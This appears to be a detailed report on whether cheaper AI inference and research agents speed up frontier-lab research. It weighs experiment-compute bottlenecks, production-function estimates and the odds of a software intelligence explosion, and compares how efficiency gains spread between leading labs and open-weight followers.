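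The main difficulty is that research output varies so much between teams. If the standard deviation is half the average output, a simple comparison of groups A and C would need about 98 teams in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% gain from cheaper tokens at the usual 5% significance level. If every team instead spent half the period with its normal token allowance and half with three times as many tokens, in random order, about 30 teams in total would be enough, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between a team's output in the two halves. This design would work only for short projects, because a team might use its extra tokens in the first half and get the result in the second. A separate group with the same token allowance but faster model output could show how much speed affects research output.

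No lab is known to have run such an experiment, but some of the necessary data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their compute, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular reports would show whether a lab's experiment compute had grown along with its use of agents, though they would not replace random assignment.

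The cut in Luna's price gives researchers outside the labs something close to a natural experiment, because OpenAI cut the price of Terra, a more capable model, by only 20% on the same day. If cheaper inference speeds up research, groups that already relied on Luna should have gained more than groups that relied on Terra. A study would have to track the groups' results and total spending as well as their use of Luna, because some of Luna's growth came from users switching from other models. For example, the programmer Simon Willison immediately moved a demonstration site from one of Google's models to Luna, which increased Luna's traffic without increasing the amount of work done.

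### Anthropic's planned 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make its models more capable. He described the wait as an experiment. Because a lab's staff, chips and older models stay much the same during the wait, it could help measure the value of a more capable model but not, by itself, the value of lower prices.

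Comparing the two weeks before and after a new model becomes available would probably mislead. Researchers who know a better model is coming may put off difficult work until they can use it, which would make progress look slower during the wait and faster afterwards. Anthropic could reduce this problem by randomly assigning when each team starts using the model.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class work had been about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A wait at Anthropic could likewise move compute to other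 projects, so the progress lost on one model would overstate the loss to the company's research overall.

Anthropic could use the 14-day wait to help answer the question about price. Capabilities researchers can't move to the new model during that time, which removes the largest source of confusion in the existing data. Anthropic could give a randomly chosen half of the teams three times their usual tokens on the older model and keep everyone's experiment compute fixed. Two weeks is too short for most research projects but long enough for kernel work, small training experiments and bug fixes, and the company could combine the results from several model releases.

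## Do experiments limit the pace even when AI labour is cheap?

A research agent can propose a new training method in minutes, but a lab has to train models with it to find out whether it works. These experiments need compute, which cheaper AI labour doesn't supply. In METR's speedrun tests, experiments already made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, so each further gain tends to take more experiments than the last. If this objection is right, a lab that adds agents but no chips will speed up for a while, then slow down as the agents wait for results.

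The objection that experiments limit the pace of research is best known as a reply to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. It applies equally to an ordinary fall in the price of inference, because this limit determines how much extra research a lab gets from extra AI labour.

### What five researchers expected

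Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee had been replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much research labour. In the scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate, and the company had enough additional chips to run the copies.

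The researchers guessed that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. A 900-fold increase in labour is nearly ten doublings, so each doubling would speed progress up by only 7% to 36%. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

The researchers disagreed about how much more the copies could learn from the same compute. One thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could get. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better planning could help a great deal. Small experiments would probably benefit most, since most of the effort goes into writing the code. But some methods do little for small models. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might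 not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

The sample is weak because it consists of five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and the interviews took place before reasoning models or capable coding agents existed. The scenario also assumed the copies were as skilled as existing staff, so the interviews don't show what smarter researchers could do with the same chips.

### How much compute past innovations took

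Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 past innovations in pre-training (the main stage of training) that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, Barnett estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper used and how fast the hardware was. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second.

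| Innovation | Operations | Hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into tokens (2016) | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 85 |
| ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips (2020) | negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention, which makes attention read less memory (2022) | 6.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2,540 |

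These numbers are small by current standards. At the $1.6 million per 10<sup>24</sup> operations that DeepSeek paid for V3, the Transformer paper's experiments would cost about $64, though small runs seldom use chips that efficiently. A quarter of the innovations required almost no operations. Like the kernels that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote, these do the same mathematics in a better way, so engineers can test them without training a whole model.

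Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed with limited compute. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half if they had been limited to eight H100s. Companies with hundreds of thousands of chips have far more compute than either limit allows, which is evidence against the strongest form of the objection.

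Barnett's estimates leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and closed labs' unpublished work, so the research actually took more compute than estimated. They also give every innovation equal weight, although Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that the most valuable ones showed their benefits only at large scale. But the original researchers had little reason to save compute and could probably have done the same work with less.

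The computation needed to develop an innovation is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took a meaningful number of operations. On that trend, the median would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2028, about a third of what V3's main training stage took. OpenAI's stock of chips grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a lab whose stock grew at that rate could easily keep up. A lab with a fixed stock could run fewer such projects each year, however many agents it had.

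### A model with a ceiling

Economists often use one formula for production with two inputs that can partly replace each other. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [aK<sup>r</sup> + (1 − a)L<sup>r</sup>]<sup>1/r</sup>

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour by people and AI, and Y is the pace of software progress, each scaled so that today's value is 1. The weight a reflects how much compute matters relative to labour today, and r measures how easily one can replace the other. At r = 1, compute and labour are interchangeable. The further r falls below zero, the more a lab needs both.

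When r is negative and L grows without limit, L<sup>r</sup> shrinks to zero, leaving only the compute term, so Y approaches a<sup>1/r</sup> × K. Progress on the same chips cannot exceed this ceiling, however many agents are added. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is twice today's pace if r = −1 and 32 times today's pace (0.5<sup>−5</sup>) if r = −0.2. The table shows the pace for different amounts of labour, with a = 0.5 and compute held fixed.

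| r | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 900 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 30 | no ceiling |

The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing that Epoch AI cited when it raised the objection. Davidson had been told that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. The five researchers' guess of 2 to 20 times is consistent with any r from −1 to about −0.07, so the interviews barely narrow the estimates.

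The value of r makes little difference to the effect of one year's fall in the cost of inference. If agents did all the labour, a threefold fall would triple L, which would raise the pace 1.5-fold at r = −1 and 1.7-fold at r = 0. After five such years, labour would be 243 times today's level, and the pace would be 2 times today's at r = −1, 7.6 times at r = −0.2 and nearly 16 times at r = 0. A lab could therefore see sizeable gains from cheaper inference for a year or two without learning much about how far experiments will eventually limit the pace.

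The ceiling also depends on *a*, which Davidson considers less important and sets at 0.5. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two thirds of AI labs' research spending. If labs spend their money well, *a* should equal that share. With *a* = 2/3, the ceiling at *r* = −0.2 drops from 32 times today's pace to 7.6 times.

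### Davidson's case for a weak limit

Davidson thinks r is most likely between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, partly out of distrust of the existing estimates. They mostly come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while AI could raise it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

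Estimates over longer periods also give values of r closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. In AI research, that could mean running smaller tests, stopping bad ones early and putting more effort into methods that need few tests, such as better software for agents. A factory may take years to reorganise, but Davidson expects fast AI researchers to do so in days or weeks. Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers should be able to speed up today's labs more than tenfold.

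A commenter on the forum version, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, argued from history that labs don't need compute and labour in nearly fixed proportions. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If the proportions were nearly fixed, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago and the share of lab budgets spent on compute should be shrinking, but it has grown.

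Davidson agreed that this counts heavily against the simple model, but thought it much weaker against a version that replaces compute with the number of large experiments a lab can run. If a useful test takes 1% as much compute as the lab's biggest training run, then:

number of tests = 100 × total compute ÷ compute of the biggest run

The biggest runs have grown at least as fast as the labs' total compute, so the number of large tests has hardly risen in ten years. Past growth in compute is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if labour grew a thousandfold and the number of large tests stayed the same.

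Davidson doubts this version too, because progress didn't slow over a decade in which the world could run fewer and fewer tests close to the size of the biggest models. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal most gains that depend on scale. Overall, Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute limits at 10% to 40%. Such an explosion would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, without new hardware.

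### What the labs' own spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well compute and labour can replace each other inside AI labs. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method uses changes in relative prices: if chips get cheaper relative to researchers and a lab responds by using much more compute per researcher, the lab can evidently replace one with the other.

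The result is an elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. In the formula, r = 1 − 1/elasticity, so there is a ceiling only if the elasticity is below 1.

Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways, and the answers are almost opposite:

| Input besides labour | Elasticity | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
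| Research compute | 2.58 | Labour can replace compute, so there is no ceiling |
| Number of experiments close to frontier size | −0.10 (not distinguishable from 0) | More labour achieves nothing without more experiments |

Both calculations use the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of it per employee, which looks like easy substitution of compute for labour. But their biggest models also grew, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests they couldn't do without it. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so the −0.10 is best read as zero.

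The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Both results would be distorted if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it was constant at some other value. The distortion would be greater in the second, where the assumption implies that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, which shows how uncertain the split between research and training is.

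The high figure isn't very stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. The lower figure corresponds to an r of about −0.12 and, with a = 0.5, a ceiling of about 300 times today's pace. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an elasticity of 1, which would mean no ceiling.

### Getting more out of each experiment

A lab short of chips can still learn more by choosing better experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning a model. They gave AI models and 24 human experts one H100 for up to 40 hours per problem. The model or expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone.

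Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.3 over the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the best available models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. In the production formula, a multiplier of 2.3 on experiments has the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips, so it raises the ceiling by the same factor.

The results may not carry over fully to frontier research, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked answers, and every experiment had to fit on one chip. The quality of the models' final solutions also improved much more slowly than the multiplier, doubling about every 15 months. The gain came from more capable models rather than cheaper ones, but the models had a time limit and no token limit, so a lab that wants to replace experiments with careful thought still needs affordable inference.

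Weaker agents can't make use of more compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved a Codex agent from older A6000 chips to H100s and had it repeat its projects. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experiment design was holding the agent back, so compute would become its main limit only once it got better at research.

Labs can also save compute if small tests reliably predict the results of large runs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and that more research could improve them. They still call the evidence on compute limits mixed, because small tests may reveal little about what works in ever larger models. If tests using a thousandth of a full run's compute are good enough, a lab can run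 a thousand of them instead of one full run. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving like this doesn't remove the limit that compute sets. For that, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones.

Finally, better training methods reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that this has happened throughout the history of AI, so a lab could keep running more experiments on the same chips. That works if researchers can test their ideas on models of a fixed ability, which take less compute to train every year, but not if they need tests close in size to the newest model, because the lab will use the same efficiency gains to make that model more powerful. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also cautions that progress elsewhere in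 software might not substantially reduce the compute that experiments need.

### Cheaper inference and cheaper training

Efficiency methods therefore differ in how much they help with a shortage of experiment compute. Cheaper inference mainly raises L, the amount of AI labour a lab can use. Cheaper training raises K, because the same chips can run more experiments.

| Method | Effect on AI labour (L) | Effect on experiments (K) |
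|---|---|---|
| MLA, DSA, speculative decoding | More agents for the same money | Cheaper rollouts and evaluations |
| DualPipe, Muon | None directly | More training runs on the same chips |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit arithmetic | More agents for the same money | More training runs and cheaper rollouts |

Inference efficiency has some effect on K because reinforcement learning experiments consist largely of rollouts. Suppose half of a lab's experiment compute goes to reinforcement learning, and rollouts take 80% of that. Cutting the compute needed for rollouts to a third would let the lab run 36% more experiments and raise the ceiling by the same percentage. For a lab that mostly tests new designs for pre-training, the ceiling would hardly change.

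Agents and experiments also compete for the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't say what the share was. If it is large, cheaper inference could help research most by freeing chips for experiments, even if the company ran no additional agents.

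### When gains would sustain themselves

Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research on a fixed number of chips. If they double the efficiency of inference, the same chips can run twice as many systems. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on the return to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles.

With a return of 2, doubling the total research makes efficiency four times as high, so the lab has four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work but half as long. With a return of 1, twice as many researchers do twice as much work, so every doubling takes the same time. With a return of 0.5, the lab has only 1.4 times as many researchers for twice the work, so each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up only if each doubling of total research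 more than doubles efficiency.

Researchers estimate the return on research effort by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1, since both have roughly tripled every year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli gets 1.07 for inference efficiency and lists earlier estimates, including one from computer chess by Erdil and colleagues and one from computer vision by Davidson and Houlden.

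| Estimate | Return | Range | Return if experiment compute is fixed | Share of gains that must reach experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.28 | not enough even at 100% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, AI labs | about 1 | none given | 0.33 | more than 100% |
| Tadepalli, inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.36 | 90% |
| Davidson and Houlden, computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.40 | 75% |
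| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.42 | 69% |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.63 | 29% |

The fourth column follows a correction by Ho and Whitfill. If compute makes up two thirds of research input and can't grow, efficiency gains increase only the remaining third. The return then falls by a factor of three, which puts every estimate below 1, even at r = 0, where the formula has no ceiling.

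Some of that loss comes back if efficiency gains also make experiments cheaper. Let p be the share of each gain that reaches experiments, so that p = 1 means a doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of useful experiments. The condition then becomes:

return × (1/3 + 2p/3) > 1

The last column gives the value of p at which each central estimate reaches the threshold. These values range from under a third to nearly 1, and nobody has measured p. Chan and colleagues calculate that returns of 1.2 to 1.9 would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They assume that no other bottleneck emerges, which in effect sets p at 1.

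Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, but it shows why cheaper inference can't sustain an acceleration by itself. If AI gets cheaper without learning to do new tasks, the tasks that only people can do will hold research back. If it learns new tasks without getting cheaper, the lab has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli therefore estimates a separate return to capability of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). In simulations over the uncertain inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases, and the return to efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. The speed at which AI gets more efficient accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

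Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to current models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with Anthropic's first coding agent. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that AI had made them four times as productive by spring 2026, the gain would be only 9% per point. With the twofold gain in METR's survey, it would be about 4%. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, so an average over 16 points may understate the effect of the newest ones.

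## When efficiency methods spread, do leading labs or followers gain more?

When training gets cheaper, more developers can afford a model of a given ability, and every developer can train a better model on the same budget. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the biggest spenders can also train better models, so they tend to reach new abilities first while older abilities spread to everyone else.

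### A shared gain and a tenfold gap

Suppose a leading lab has 1,000 units of training compute and a follower has 100. Both adopt the same series of methods, each with a compute multiplier of 3.

| | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Ratio | Follower relative to the leader's starting level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| After one 3x gain | 3,000 | 300 | 10 | 30% |
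| After two | 9,000 | 900 | 10 | 90% |
| After three | 27,000 | 2,700 | 10 | 270% |

The follower gets much closer to what the leader could do at the start, and passes that level with the third gain. Each gain also multiplies the leader's effective compute by the same factor, so the leader still has ten times as much as the follower.

How long the follower takes to reach the leader's old level depends on how fast both are moving:

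lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If methods improve threefold a year and neither lab buys more chips, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is 2.1 years behind. If both labs also quadruple their compute each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the same gap puts the follower 11 months behind. A follower can therefore be less than a year behind and still have far less compute.

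The example assumes that both labs get each method at the same time, that the leader doesn't increase its spending faster than the follower, and that extra ability is always useful. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large companies raised their training budgets much faster than others did, and they keep many of their methods secret, so their lead can grow. But a follower that downloads another company's weights doesn't have to pay for training.

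Performance on some tasks also has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better one is worth almost nothing today. Once the leader reaches that ceiling, further efficiency gains help only the labs below it. Leaders benefit more in direct contests such as algorithmic trading, where a small lead can bring most of the reward.

### How much compute explains

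Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

Mertens and colleagues use a regression to explain each model's score by its training compute, release period and developer. They treat whatever these three factors don't explain as specific to the model. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last of three periods scored 0.69 higher on the same scale than models from the first. They convert that difference into compute by calculating 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, so shared progress between those periods was worth about 7.5 times as much compute.

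| Source of difference | Size in compute |
|---|---|
| Growth in the best model's training compute | nearly 5,000x |
| Shared progress between the first and last periods | 7.5x |
| Most efficient developer compared with small developers | 61x |
| Efficient and inefficient models from the same developer (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41x |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, with the share rising from 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Better methods mattered much more below the frontier. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared ones. These results fit the two effects well. Efficiency gains let many developers match older abilities with far less compute, while the developers that trained the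 largest models got the top scores.

The evidence for the 7.5x figure is weaker than it looks. All of the shared gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. When Mertens and colleagues included only the 122 models from major developers, their coefficients implied a shared gain of about 2.2x, which was not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

The 80% to 90% figure depends on uncertain estimates for closed models. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used a third party's estimate of about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's later Grok 4. GPT-4.5 also looks surprisingly inefficient for an OpenAI model, as it would if the estimate were too high. When they repeated the analysis without the third-party estimates, compute was still the largest factor.

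A regression like this can't show how methods spread. It gives each company a single efficiency level for the whole period, so a lab that led for six months with a secret method looks the same as one with a small permanent lead. The shared gain would also be the same whether labs copied one another or made the same discoveries independently. A company that distils a rival's model appears to have efficient methods of its own. MLA and other methods that mainly save inference compute barely affect the estimates, because the regression includes only training compute.

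These estimates also depend on the test used. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11x instead of 7.5x, and the spread within developers was 186x instead of 41x. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which have since become the most important kind.

### Gains that grow with scale

The regression assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this was wrong for the switch to the Transformer, the most important advance of the past decade.

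In experiments with small models, Transformers needed less compute than LSTMs, the design that most language models used before 2017, to reach the same prediction error. They needed 7.9 times less to reach a fairly high error and 29 times less to reach a lower one, which took more compute for both designs. If that trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage would be about 350 times. A better balance between model size and training data reduced the compute needed by another 3.7 times at that scale, but made little difference at smaller ones.

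Most of the other changes they tested, such as new activation functions and ways to encode word order, improved efficiency by less than 2x each, and the gain hardly depended on scale. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes in their small-scale tests together gave 7.9x, compared with 21.7x if the separate results are multiplied.

By their estimates, progress from 2012 to 2023 multiplied training efficiency by about 20 for runs of 10<sup>16</sup> operations and by 3,360 for runs of 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. If the gain rises smoothly between those points, a lab with ten times as much compute gets a gain about 2.3 times as large. The tenfold gap between the labs then becomes 23-fold, measured in the compute that the old methods would have needed. Google published the Transformer for anyone to use, and followers gained a great deal from it, but the labs with the most compute gained more.

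Large labs may also have an advantage in finding such methods, since a lab that can afford only small tests might discard them.

The evidence for this is limited, despite the large numbers. The biggest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so extending the trend to 2023 budgets means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also covered no innovations after 2023 and assumed a constant 2x gain for mixture of experts, so they didn't test whether the gains from DeepSeek's newer methods grow with scale. Inference methods can favour large operators for a different reason, because a mixture-of-experts model is cheap to run only when many users share the chips.

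### Can copying make up for ten times less compute?

Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that followers probably can't make up for having much less compute than the leading labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A follower could try to offset this disadvantage by inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods or training on the leader's outputs. Each of these helps the follower catch up only if it benefits the follower more than the leader.

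Epoch AI doesn't see followers as having an advantage in inventing new methods. Having fewer resources does push followers to take risks on unusual methods, while a leader has more to lose if a huge training run fails. But leaders can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and most of the biggest ideas, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

Leading labs and followers copy each other. Leaders read DeepSeek's papers, and DeepSeek studies their products. Innovation economists seem to consider such spillovers important, but Epoch AI doubts that they can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. In one estimate it cites, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms with similar technology increase their research by 10%. Distillation favours followers, but Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute they need severalfold rather than tenfold.

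The best evidence against this argument comes from Epoch AI's own data. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150.0, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its model with 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and OpenAI with 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 11 times as many. If methods improve threefold a year, six months of shared progress would account for a factor of only about 1.7. Moonshot must have made up most of the remaining factor of nearly seven in other ways, such as distillation, better data or methods of its own, unless the estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI calls speculative, is far too high.

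In July, a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, came closer still. It ranked above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for front-end coding on Arena, where users vote on models' answers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). It tied with Sol in Arena's broader text ranking and cost much less to use. But votes measure users' preferences, and Moonshot's total compute isn't public, so K3's rankings don't show how large a gap the company overcame.

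These cases are evidence that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute need not fall far behind, but they don't show that a follower can take the lead. Since 2023, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has come from the United States.

### How far behind are the followers?

Estimates of the current lag range from about two to eight months. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from January to May 2026 with the best closed models of earlier dates. It counted an open model as caught up unless the closed one was significantly better. By that generous rule, open-weight models were four months behind on average, compared with three months in an earlier study that ended in October 2025. The lag was six months if an open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a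 range of four to 14 months.

In spring 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro lagged by eight months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used an index of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

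| Source | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on release in November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

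Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model by Raschka's measure, and Ergo is the leading American one. Each model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Lags at release have shown no clear trend since 2024: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. It scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, a public test, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. GLM-5.2 showed a similar pattern.

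Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. The ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe is another possible explanation. When the best models already answer over 90% of the questions, a follower can score almost as well as the leader without matching its ability on harder work. The longer lags on private and difficult tests are therefore probably the better guide to research work, which rarely resembles a public benchmark.

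The gap in hacking ability is similar. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a lag of three to eight months corresponds to a gap of about two to five times in effective compute. A tenfold gap in compute would by itself mean a lag of 11 months. This rough comparison suggests that followers make up part of their disadvantage, but not all of it, through copying, distillation and good engineering.

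All these studies compare released models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so followers may be further behind the leaders' internal models than the table shows.

### When both sides have research agents

Labs that lead in models could also come to lead in research, because they can run more agents, use their best models before anyone else, and draw on more chips to test what the agents produce. Epoch AI warned that this could widen the gap in ability between leaders and followers even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

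This lead doesn't necessarily grow when inference gets cheaper for both labs. Suppose each spends half of its research budget on inference, and the price of inference falls to a third. By the budget formula, each can then do 1.5 times as much research, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the follower instead spends only 30% on inference, it can do 1.25 times as much, and a tenfold gap grows to twelvefold. The same method therefore gives a bigger boost to the lab that has handed more of its work to agents, which will often be the leader.

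Leaders' better internal models are a more serious problem for followers. For example, a follower might be six months behind a leader when both start using research agents. The leader's agents might double its pace of research, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic, while the follower's weaker agents make it only 1.5 times as fast.

| Time since both adopted agents | Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag in calendar months |
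|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 |
| 4 months | 8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 12 | 6 |
| 24 months | 18 | 9 |

The lag shrinks at first because the follower is now making quickly the same progress that the leader made at the old, slower pace. After a year the lag is back to six months, but each of those months contains twice as much progress. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If METR is right that Anthropic has been speeding up, the recent figures of three to eight months are less reassuring for followers than the same figures would have been in 2024.

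Followers have research agents too, in large part because efficiency methods have spread. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the leading closed models. By Raschka's measure, a lab that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets a model about as capable as Anthropic's best public model of early September 2026. The lab pays only for the chips, without a rival's profit margin, and no terms forbid it from using the outputs to build a competing model.

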